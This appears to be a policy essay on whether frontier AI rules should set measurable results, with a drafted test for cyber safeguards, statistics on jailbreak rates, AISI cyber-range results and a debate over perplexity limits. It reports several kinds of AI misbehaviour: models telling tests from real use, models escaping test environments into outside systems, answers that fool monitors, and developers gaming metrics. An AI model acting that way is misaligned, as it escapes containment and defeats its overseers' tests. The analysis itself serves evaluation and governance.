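These cases support four conditions, although so few cases can't prove that the four are sufficient.

**The result must be measurable.** New Zealand's code did not meet this condition. Volkswagen's cars were subject to a precise limit and still failed, so a precise limit is not enough on its own. The medicine containers show that a single measure may also be inadequate if companies can meet it by sacrificing something else that matters.

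**The test must resemble real use.** Most diesels could pass the laboratory cycle while polluting heavily on the road, so it was a poor test even without fraud. The IMT requirement for zero interruption was similarly weak because it could be met in a single favourable situation. A test must also represent the people at risk, since a crash test with a dummy in the driver's seat reveals little about the passenger's safety.

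**The product must not be able to adapt to the test.** Manufacturers will always design for a test, and a good test makes use of this. The danger is that a product can pass without the improvement carrying over to ordinary use. Unlike a steel frame, engine software can distinguish a laboratory test from driving on a road, and some AI models can also distinguish tests from ordinary use.

**Failures must be noticed early enough to correct.** IIHS found the passenger-side gap about four years after introducing its driver-side test, and carmakers closed most of it within a few more years. But Volkswagen drivers couldn't see or smell the excess nitrogen oxides, and New Zealand homeowners couldn't see inside their walls.

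The last condition affects how strictly the others must hold. IIHS could begin with an incomplete test because it could learn from crashes what to fix, and each crash harmed a limited number of people. When a failure may stay hidden for years, or do irreversible damage the first time, regulators need a much better test before they allow the product's release.

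## Do today's frontier AI rules set results or procedures?

Almost all of today's frontier AI rules set procedures. As of December 2026, frontier developers in Europe and the United States must, or have pledged to, write safety plans, follow them, test their models and report serious incidents. No published rule limits how often a model may give usable weapon instructions, or makes release depend on staying under such a limit. Rules that refer to risk thresholds usually let the developer choose them.

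| Instrument | Central duty | Safety result with a number? | Who sets the risk thresholds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for models with "systemic risk" | Evaluate models, assess and reduce risks, report incidents, keep models secure | No | The Act does not say |
| EU Code of Practice | Write and follow a safety framework | No | Developer |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | Publish and follow a safety framework | No | Developer |
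| Companies' own frameworks | Add safeguards when a model becomes dangerous enough | Rarely | Developer |
| White House Accord | Set up internal controls, a team to check them, outside audits and board oversight | No | Developer |

### Europe: broad duties and a voluntary code

The EU AI Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models start at 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOPs), the basic calculations used in training. The European AI Office can also apply these duties to smaller models. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, lists the four duties in the table and calls them "broadly worded". For example, the Act requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" but doesn't define "adequate".

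Legislators left the detail out of the Act because generative AI was new, and relied on a Code of Practice to supply it. The Code is voluntary, but companies that sign it commit to specific measures, such as defining measurable tiers for each serious risk and explaining which tiers are acceptable. This is closer to a performance requirement than anything in the Act, but each company defines its own tiers. Two signatories can therefore accept different amounts of risk and both comply, much as if the ITU had let every proponent pick its own latency limit.

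The Act also provides for harmonised standards, which are technical documents written by European standards bodies. A company that follows them is legally presumed to comply. The European Commission's original request to those bodies, in 2023, covered high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, but not general-purpose models. The Act lets frontier developers rely on the Code until a standard for their models exists. If Europe ever adopts numerical limits for frontier models, such a standard would be a natural place for them.

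### Three states, one template

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, use "the same core regulatory template", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The law firm DLA Piper (2026) says all three require developers to "implement, comply with, and publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risks. SB 53 requires a company to describe the "thresholds used by the large frontier developer" to judge whether a model could pose such a risk, which strongly suggests that the developer chooses them.

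Under these laws, a company that breaks its own published promises now breaks the law, though it can reduce that risk by promising less. In Illinois, the penalty is up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

Illinois went further than the other two states by requiring an annual independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The requirement starts in 2028. The auditor will check compliance, so a developer with lenient thresholds could pass as easily as one with strict ones.

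The three laws contain plenty of numbers, as does the EU Code, but the numbers do other jobs:

| What the number decides | Examples |
|---|---|
| Which developers have the heaviest duties | Models above 10²⁶ FLOPs and annual revenue of at least $500 million (California, New York) |
| What counts as a catastrophe | More than 50 deaths, or more than $1 billion in damage (all three states) |
| How fast to report an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger (California, Illinois); 72 hours, or 24 (New York); 2 to 15 days depending on the harm (EU Code) |

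The definition of a catastrophe looks most like a safety limit, but it describes the size of a harm and not how likely the harm is allowed to be. ITU's reliability requirement for 5G set both an event and a probability. A comparable AI rule would have to cap the chance that a model contributes to 50 deaths in a year and specify how to estimate that chance. SB 53 instead covers "foreseeable and material" risks, which leaves the probability to judgement.

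### What companies promise

Many of these laws require companies to do what the leading ones had already said they would do. Twenty companies eventually signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024, agreeing to set thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable" unless adequately reduced. Companies then published frameworks that link capability levels to safeguards.

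Some of these thresholds contain numbers. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 set its highest level for AI self-improvement partly by speed. A model reaches that level if it brings about a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time such progress took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months. An outsider with access to OpenAI's records could try to check whether a model had done so.

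But the figure measures how capable the model is, so it determines when OpenAI should apply stronger safeguards, not how well they must work. OpenAI also chose the figure, would measure the model against it and can revise the document. CSIS cites a 2025 review by the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, which found that only three of seven firms reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks.

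### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from six AI companies signed a two-page accord with four layers of commitments. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the first, which is to "implement robust internal controls to monitor the capabilities and alignment of their models". An internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee then check that the controls are "operating as intended" or receive reports about them, but controls that operate as intended can still be too weak.

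The safety accord that Trump and six AI companies signed creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

In December the companies agreed to have "minimum internal standards" for their technical safety controls in place by 31 January 2027 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). Unlike ITU's minimums for IMT, which were the same for every candidate, these standards are internal to each company. The deadline was published without any figure that the standards must contain. The signatories did agree to meet regularly to develop common standards, and they accepted that legislators might eventually turn the commitments into law, so shared numbers could still emerge.

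### Exceptions, and a test that outsiders can't read

One phrase in the accord does describe a result. The companies' controls are supposed to ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Taken literally, this allows no failures, which is stricter than any ITU target. It is also underspecified, because the accord does not define "unintended" or include a test.

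Some signatories would already have had trouble meeting it. Mascellino notes that Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed incidents in which models went beyond their test environments.

Another exception was in California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. The bill would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, and an inspector could have checked for that ability. The requirement was one of the bill's most controversial provisions, and CSIS did not find it in any of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York.

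The most important exception may be a framework for evaluating AI models that the White House has declined to publish. It reviewed the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others in August 2026, according to Fortune's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). The government's scheme for testing models before release is formally voluntary, but Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, wrote that month that the administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria".

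ARI was campaigning for published rules at the time and did not list the releases it meant. If its account is right, the US government may already be applying its own pass marks. But an unpublished test lacks much of what made the IMT process useful. Companies that haven't been shown the test can't design for it, and independent evaluators can't repeat it or point out where it is vague.

As expected, every published law and code in the first table sets process requirements built around developers' own thresholds. The partial exceptions are a few company thresholds, one phrase in a voluntary accord and possibly a confidential government test.

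### Start with principles, or with a government minimum?

The lack of numbers in early rules is consistent with what Schuett and colleagues recommend. They want governments to first require developers to follow high-level principles, ensure that regulators and third parties closely monitor how developers do so, and urgently build up expertise. They think the rules should probably become more specific over time.

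Schuett and colleagues base their case largely on the assumptions that developers are best placed to invent safety practices and that regulators have limited expertise and information. An official who couldn't write a good test for sabotage by an AI model might still be able to see that a company's own test was poor. Schuett and colleagues list seven such assumptions and accept that more specific rules might be preferable if those assumptions turn out to be wrong.

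Their plan depends on close oversight, the part governments have been slowest to adopt. New Zealand's leaky homes showed the danger of setting broad goals without competent checks. Legislators dropped mandatory outside evaluation from the final versions of the California and New York laws. Developers need only disclose whether they used it.

ARI wants the government to set minimum standards from the start. Under the plan in ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (August 2026), each large developer would still write its own framework, covering five areas:

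- chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats
- cyberattacks
- automated AI research
- harmful manipulation
- loss of control

The framework would have to include thresholds "expressed in terms of model behavior or evaluation results", and a federal regulator would decide whether they were adequate. Developers would contribute evidence, but ARI says that "input is different from authorship". It makes a good case that a company isn't really bound by safety commitments it can rewrite whenever they become inconvenient.

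This plan could produce genuine performance requirements, because the regulator could reject any threshold laxer than a common minimum. However, ARI also wants the minimum never to fall, which is risky when the science is young. A regulator with a poor AI test should be able to drop it, as IIHS dropped its roof-strength test. ARI would let the regulator relax a technical standard if the public's margin of safety didn't shrink, but the regulator would need a trusted measure of that margin to show this, and the lack of one is much of the problem. As a partial safeguard, the scheme would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

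A government minimum also needs staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a different federal proposal, in which the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would have to evaluate models before release. The evaluation would be compulsory, but no model could fail it, since CAISI could not block a release and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline.

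### Could the market write the standards?

Yoo prefers voluntary standards that compete for users, each with five components:

- **Performance requirements** may need to differ even within one industry.
- **Data disclosure** covers the sources, accuracy, age and range of the training data, and how much of it is synthetic. Models are less reliable outside the range of their data. The property company Zillow lost more than $1 billion on an algorithm-based house-buying programme when the pandemic changed the housing market.
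- **Validation methods** explain how the developer tested the system. The IEEE standard for automated driving lists seven, including mathematical proof, simulation and trials on public roads.
- **Protection against attack** covers both tampering with training data and prompts meant to make a model misbehave. Yoo notes that publishing the details can help attackers.
- **Acceptable risk** states how much failure the developer considers tolerable.

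Only the first of these is a performance requirement. Most of the others help customers judge a test result, which ITU's evaluators would have recognised as necessary. But under the last, as under the state laws, the developer still decides how much risk is acceptable.

Yoo relies on customers to make sure that decision is made honestly. A hospital that builds a diagnostic tool on someone else's model needs to know how reliable the model is, and the company that sells the final product carries most of the liability. Both have good reason to reject a weak standard. A voluntary standard can also change faster than a statute.

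This works much less well for the dangers that frontier AI laws address. Most people harmed by a weapon built with a model's help are not the model's customers, so they can't choose a stricter standard. Yoo concedes that voluntary standards can lead to races to the bottom and industry capture, but replies that government rules have the same weaknesses. That is a fair warning about regulators, but it doesn't solve the problem that victims have no say in voluntary standards.

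### Regulate the model or the company?

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) that the law should focus on the company instead of the individual model. Training-compute thresholds can miss a model that gains its abilities by calculating for longer before it answers. Some dangers also arise before there is a product to test, such as when a company uses a new model internally or fails to protect it from theft. A large developer will probably outlast any particular model, so a regulator can get to know the company.

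According to CSIS, the research group Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that three models were above 10²⁶ FLOPs and about fifteen were between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. Lowering the compute threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOPs would therefore have increased the number of covered models from three to about eighteen.

But a company's size is only a proxy too. A small firm might build something dangerous cheaply, and a well-managed large one might still release a model with a serious flaw. Regulators who supervise companies also tend to write process requirements, because they can inspect a company's procedures more easily than they can predict what its next model will do.

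Frontier AI rules can cover both companies and their models. California, New York and ARI all combine a compute threshold with a threshold for the company's revenue or spending. A regulator could use a company's size to decide whether it must comply and still require each of its models to pass the same test. Car regulators similarly oversee manufacturers and crash-test their cars.

### Amodei's outline and the charge of regulatory capture

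Anthropic, which makes Claude, has been pressing for binding federal rules. In June 2026 it proposed compulsory independent testing of the most powerful models and government authority to block or delay dangerous releases, as Quartz (2026) reported. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in an essay of November 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Amodei's outline for Congress includes:

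- mandatory risk assessments
- outside testing
- evaluators who work inside the companies
- government power to block risky training
- a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one

Most of these requirements are procedural. The waiting period specifies only a length of time, so a developer could wait 90 days and learn nothing. The power to block training could affect results more, depending on the criteria officials use. Amodei's main argument for a law is that policy moves far more slowly than AI, and that voluntary restraint is hard to sustain when rivals may not join in.

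*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the proposals have had "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", which means regulation that ends up serving the companies it is supposed to control (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, December 2026). Large companies can afford assessments and resident evaluators that might ruin a smaller rival, and they can steer the tests towards things they already do well.

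Sacks had made a more specific complaint in October about a draft bill written by Anthropic. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes his warning that its threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". His concern about a fixed compute threshold is reasonable, since more companies can afford training runs of a given size over time. But Anthropic's June proposal also covered only companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in research spending, which would exempt almost any startup. If the later bill kept such a condition, his complaint is much weaker.

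Bolt (2026) reported in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* that Sacks also asked in September why AI companies needed the government's permission to slow down. They don't need it, but a company that slows down alone may fall behind, so even a sincere company has reason to want a rule that applies to all of them.

Anthropic's self-interest doesn't make its proposals wrong. 3GPP's members had a similar interest in ITU's targets, but those targets were public, so outsiders could criticise them. The danger of capture is a good reason to publish AI thresholds and to give someone other than the leading developers the final say over them.

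Congress may not get that far. Londono (2026) observes in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, that members of the new Congress have shown an appetite for heavier AI regulation. But any bill would have to survive a veto from a president whose administration prefers light regulation.

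## Which AI safety properties could be written as measurable requirements?

How well a model's safeguards resist misuse is probably the safety property that best suits an IMT-style requirement. An evaluator can count how often the safeguards fail, and the rule doesn't need to specify how the developer should prevent failures. Evaluators can also test whether a model can carry out a dangerous task, such as breaking into a company network. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist suggested measuring a model's general ability with a single number, which rival developers could use to set shared limits.

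### A draft requirement for safeguards

Safeguards include training a model to refuse harmful requests and filtering its answers. A requirement for safeguards against cyberattacks might look like the table below. The figures are illustrative, since governments would have to decide how many failures to accept.

| Element | Draft rule |
|---|---|
| Quantity | The share of requests for prohibited cyberattack help that produce a usable answer, and the time skilled testers need to find a reusable way past the safeguards |
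| Threshold | Fewer than 1 usable answer in 1,000 requests, and no reusable bypass within 40 hours |
| System | The exact version that customers will get, with all its safeguards on |
| Routine test | The evaluator draws 3,000 requests at random from a large secret pool and sends each one once, from a fresh account |
| Expert test | Ten teams of experienced testers work separately. Each has 40 hours, $10,000 for computing and the same access as the public, including the model's weights if the developer plans to publish them |
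| Method | Two specialists judge each answer without knowing which system produced it, and a third settles disagreements |
| Pass rule | No usable answer in the routine test and no bypass in the expert test |

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them can run the model on their own computers.

The hardest word to define is "usable". One option is to count an answer as usable if it gets someone with basic programming skills past a step they would not have solved with an hour of web searching. Without such a definition, two specialists could disagree about whether the same answer is usable.

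The pool of requests has to be secret, because a developer that knew the 3,000 requests could train its model to refuse those and little else. This differs from IMT, where ITU publishes its test conditions so that any group can repeat the tests. The evaluator could still publish a sample and explain how it built the pool.

The two tests work like ITU's pairing of average speed with speed for the worst-served users, because a good result on ordinary requests can't make up for weakness against experts. But a developer could still pass the draft's tests by making its model refuse every question about computer security. That would hurt the people who defend networks, much as childproof medicine containers were a problem for the many adults who couldn't open them. A separate limit on refusing legitimate requests would close this gap. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its GPT-6 Astra model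 already reports on both, saying that Astra handles unsafe requests better than its predecessor and makes fewer unnecessary refusals.

### Two ways to comply

Under the draft, developers could use very different methods, such as leaving dangerous material out of the training data. The Chinese developer Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data for its Kimi K3.1 Pro model. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, although its predecessor had scored 33%.

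A developer could instead leave the training data alone and filter the output. A second program then reads each answer before the user sees it and blocks any that would help an attacker.

The evaluator runs the same tests on both systems and treats a failed request the same whether the model lacks the knowledge or a filter stopped the answer. Moonshot's scores suggest that removing data might not be enough by itself, but the company would be free to add refusal training or any other method that worked.

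The rule about access makes the expert test harder for some designs. Moonshot published Kimi's weights in November, and anyone who has a model's weights can run it without a filter. To add knowledge the model never had, they would have to train it further. A company therefore gets full credit for its filter if it keeps the weights private and none if it publishes them. That reflects a real difference in risk, but developers of open models could fairly object that the rule allows every design in principle but may be impossible for theirs to meet in practice.

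### How many trials would it take?

A system that gives no usable answers in a test may still have a failure rate above zero. Statisticians ask how high the true rate could be before a clean result became surprising, and usually draw the line at a 5% chance. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this equal to 0.05:

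(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small rates ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

A limit ten times stricter therefore requires ten times as many trials. The last column assumes that one specialist spends a minute on each answer.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | Grading time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 5 hours |
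| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 50 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 5,000 hours |

The bottom row corresponds to the 99.999% reliability that ITU required of 5G. Evaluators could simulate packet delivery with little effort, and a packet either arrives in time or doesn't. For an AI model, 5,000 hours would take one specialist nearly three years of full-time work, and the draft calls for two specialists.

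Software can grade answers much faster, but it makes mistakes that matter at these rates. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) discusses one kind. It cites Panfilov and colleagues, who found that frontier models can respond to harmful requests with dishonest answers that fooled every output-based monitor in the study. If an answer looks dangerous but is too wrong to be useful, an automatic grader will record a failure even though the answer did no harm.

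The draft's demand for a perfect score would also reject many good systems. Suppose a system's true failure rate is 1 in 5,000, five times better than required. It would still have a 45% chance of giving at least one usable answer in 3,000 requests. A longer test can forgive a few failures and still rule out a rate of 1 in 1,000 with the same confidence:

| Failures allowed | Trials needed | Chance that the 1-in-5,000 system passes |
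|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 55% |
| 1 | 4,750 | 75% |
| 2 | 6,300 | 87% |
| 3 | 7,750 | 93% |

A standards body could let developers choose a row, but it should require them to choose before testing begins. Otherwise, a developer that failed the short test could keep testing until it passed by chance.

### Why a determined attacker breaks the calculation

The 3/*n* rule assumes that trials are independent and that they resemble the requests the system will get in use. A determined attacker breaks both assumptions by looking for requests that work and learning from each refusal. Once attackers find a technique, it may work on many other requests, and they can share it.

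Suppose that 1 in 100,000 randomly worded requests gets past a model's safeguards. An attacker who works out what the successful requests have in common might then succeed nearly 100% of the time, even though the model hasn't changed. The original rate would still be correct for randomly worded requests, but it wouldn't apply to people who deliberately look for ways past the safeguards.

The evaluator's own requests may also be less independent than they look. If someone produced 3,000 requests by rewording 50 ideas, the test might provide little more information than 50 requests would. In that case the upper bound is closer to 3/50, or 6%, than to 0.1%.

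This is why the draft's expert test counts teams and hours instead of requests. But ten teams are a small sample. If all ten fail, the exact formula gives an upper bound of 26%, so the next equally skilled team could still have a one-in-four chance of succeeding within 40 hours. The evaluator would need about 300 teams to lower the bound to 1%.

A time-based limit would at least make clear what it guarantees. Manufacturers have long sold safes rated by how many minutes they withstand an expert with specified tools, and buyers don't take the rating to mean that nobody can open the safe.

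### What evaluators already measure

Some parts of the draft already exist in AILuminate, a benchmark that the industry consortium MLCommons launched in December 2024. It sends a chatbot about 12,000 secret prompts covering 12 kinds of hazard, such as violent crime, and uses software to judge the answers. Developers can practise on a separate public set. MLCommons then awards one of five grades, four of which depend on a comparison with reference models:

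| Grade | Share of answers that break the rules |
|---|---|
| Excellent | Below 0.1% |
| Very good | Less than half the reference rate |
| Good | Between half and 1.5 times the reference rate |
| Fair | Between 1.5 and 3 times the reference rate |
| Poor | More than 3 times the reference rate |

If the reference models broke the rules in 2% of answers, for example, a system would need a rate below 1% to be graded "very good". Because grades are relative, MLCommons doesn't have to decide how much harm is acceptable, and buyers can see which products are better. But "good" then means about as safe as the reference models, which may not be safe enough, and choosing different reference models could change a system's grade.

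The top grade has a fixed threshold of 1 in 1,000, the same as in the draft. MLCommons uses 12,000 prompts, which is enough to support that figure for the test as a whole but not for each hazard, because a perfect score on about 1,000 prompts only rules out rates above 0.3%. The prompts mostly imitate ordinary users, but in October 2025 MLCommons published a draft benchmark for jailbreaks, which are techniques that get a model to ignore its safeguards.

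The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has more experience with skilled attacks. Its testers look for universal jailbreaks, which work on a wide range of harmful requests. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 states that they had found one in every system they tested, but that finding them was taking longer. For biological misuse, it took ten minutes on one model and more than seven hours on another released six months later.

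Those results suggest that a requirement could workably be set in hours of expert effort. They also suggest that the draft's 40 hours would have been very demanding in 2025. A regulator that set such a limit without checking what developers could achieve might ban every model, which could be the right decision but should not happen by accident. AISI has not set its own pass mark. In its 2025 guidance on evaluating safeguards, it asks developers to state what their safeguards must achieve and then gather evidence, which is a process requirement.

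Figures from different evaluators are hard to compare. The usual measure is the attack success rate, but one group may report the share of attempts that succeed, while another reports the share of requests for which at least one attempt succeeds. If each attempt has a 1% chance, the first group will report 1%. The second, allowing 100 attempts per request, will report 63%. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite a study by Chouldechova and colleagues (2025), which found that "measurement choices, not attack quality, often drive the reported differences". ITU would have had the same problem if each evaluation group had chosen its own message size and deadline.

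Developers often compare a new model with their previous one, which avoids some of these problems. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own set of cyber jailbreak tests, a big improvement on 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. It would be unfair to judge the remaining 8.5%, or 85 in every 1,000, against the draft's limit of 1 in 1,000, because OpenAI's set consists of jailbreaks rather than ordinary requests, and the model's refusals are only one layer of its safeguards. However, OpenAI's safety overview doesn't give a refusal rate that would have been too low for release.

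The same overview also reports how often a model oversteps its authority while doing ordinary work. In a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks for OpenAI's coding assistant, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol. A requirement could cap the number of flags per 10,000 tasks for every developer, though a model that recognised the simulation might behave worse outside it.

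### Dangerous capability and a setup error

A model that can't carry out an attack needs few safeguards against people who ask it to, so regulators would also want to measure dangerous capabilities. Companies' own thresholds are often too vague for this. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) reviews the criticisms and gives an example from OpenAI's framework, "meaningfully improved assistance" with weapons, which observers could reasonably interpret differently. It cites a better standard from the British government, which wants thresholds specific enough that "multiple observers with access to the same information would agree".

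Pistillo proposes that standards bodies break each dangerous capability into the smaller skills it depends on. Evaluators could then test for each skill separately and get some warning before a model acquired all of them.

AISI tests some capabilities more directly. Its cyber ranges are simulated company networks that a model tries to break into without human help. The hardest so far, Zero Energy, has stronger defences than an earlier range and, according to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), "no deliberately planted route to compromise". AISI reported these results on 1 December:

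| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The times and costs come from Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The five hours in the headline was GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that a configuration mistake in AISI's test gave the models more initial access to internal systems than planned. They had no login details, but AISI considers that they effectively started as an intruder who already had a foothold. AISI had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and no security team was watching the network.

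Suppose a rule said that no developer may release a model able to compromise a hardened network. The verdict on GPT-6.2 Astra would depend on the rest of the sentence:

| Condition added to the rule | Verdict from these runs |
|---|---|
| Starting with a foothold inside | Fails |
| Starting from outside | Unknown |
| While a security team is responding | Unknown |
| With the safeguards customers would face | Unknown |

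An evaluator who left out the setup error might have reported a failure under the second rule, although the evidence supports a failure only under the first. AISI disclosed the error, and its next version of the range will test the two starting points separately. ITU does roughly the same by giving indoor and rural networks their own test environments.

Capability tests need far fewer trials than safeguard tests if the model succeeds. Twelve successes in twelve runs put the true success rate above about 78%, with 95% confidence. Failures are much weaker evidence that a model lacks the capability. Thesis9 notes that GPT-5.6 Sol might have solved the range with more time or different prompting, and AISI describes the results as "a floor, not a ceiling". A regulator can therefore prove that a model is dangerous with such a test more easily than prove that it is safe.

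Zero Energy also became outdated on the first day, although AISI had spent five months building it and expected it to remain difficult for some time. A pass-or-fail result no longer distinguishes the two Astra models, but their times and costs still do. AISI can't quantify how much harder Zero Energy is than the range that a model first solved in April, so results from the two don't share a common scale.

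### Perplexity as a speed limit

Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before, would provide a common scale. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers should use it to compare models and inform shared safety standards.

Language models process text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step the model gives every possible next token a probability. Suppose a model gave the four correct tokens of a short sentence probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Multiplying these gives 1/256. The fourth root of 256 is 4, so the perplexity is 4, which is the same uncertainty as an even choice among four tokens at each step. A better model that gave every correct token a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2.

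Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, which they also call loss. With natural logarithms, a perplexity of 4 becomes 1.39 and a perplexity of 2 becomes 0.69. *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI* (Faisal, 2026) gives some of the figures OpenAI published for its own models on this scale: about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for a more recent model.

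Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at around 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. He proposes "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", which developers would promise not to cross until they reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example is a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

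This is the most IMT-like proposal for frontier AI so far. It would hold all developers to the same limit, using a number any of them can calculate. Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, called perplexity "a natural metric" for such limits, according to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). A METR colleague thought it much better than a limit on training compute, because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same compute.

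But an IMT target is a minimum that a good design should exceed, while this proposal would set a maximum on how capable a model may be. Perplexity also doesn't measure safety. The proposal is incomplete as a requirement too, since it doesn't specify which text to use, who would check the results or exactly what would count as reaching the milestone.

One missing detail is how to count tokens. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does. Suppose two developers' models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 12. If the first developer splits the passage into 12 tokens and the second splits it into 15, their losses per token are 1.0 and 0.8, and the second model appears much closer to the limit. OpenAI staff replied that this was easy to correct, and they are probably right,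 because evaluators could divide by the number of characters instead.

The choice of text may matter too. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the shape of OpenAI's curve might come from how the company measured it, and critics objected that OpenAI had tested its models on computer code, which newer models are trained on more heavily. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov tested open-weight models on three mixtures of text, correcting for differences in tokens. The results were closely correlated across the mixtures, so the choice of text made little difference, at least for those models.

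Gaming would be harder to prevent. Unlike Volkswagen, which wanted its cars to look better in the test than they were, a developer near a perplexity limit would want its model to look worse. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. The model could be extremely capable, but its perplexity is infinite because it gives some correct tokens a probability of zero.

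An auditor would notice that trick, but there could be subtler ones. Larsen and colleagues think auditors would need to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model further to bring out abilities that the developer had hidden. They would still like companies to adopt the limit, provided a reasonable third party oversees it, because the companies could amend the standard as problems were found.

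### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published his company's loss figures and called loss "an excellent research tool", but named three drawbacks to using it as a limit.

Kaplan's main objection is that perplexity measures only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model practises tasks such as coding and receives rewards for good results. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, gives the scores that he used for comparison, from an index of overall capability:

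| OpenAI model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About the same as o1 and o3 | 127 |
| o1 | About the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | About the same as GPT-4o | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |

A perplexity limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 was more capable, because perplexity is an imperfect proxy for capability.

Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under such a limit. He fitted a linear model to 19 open-weight reasoning models, predicting each one's capability score from its perplexity and release date. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points for the best open-weight models overall. If the same pattern holds elsewhere, progress under a perplexity limit would continue at about 52% of its previous speed, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. Ivanov is unsure whether it holds for the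 leading closed models, especially since companies under a limit would put more effort into the second stage.

The second drawback Kaplan raises is that developers could very easily change their training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model. Davidmanheim agrees that deliberately gaming the loss would be fairly easy, but thinks most other plausible measures would be even easier to game.

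The third drawback is that a limit covering only text prediction may do harm, because companies will lean more heavily on reinforcement learning. Kaplan believes this carries a greater risk of producing models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic has thousands of practice environments for reinforcement learning, and there is evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that Anthropic also warned that developers could use the waiting time to find better training methods, then leap ahead as soon as the limit was lifted.

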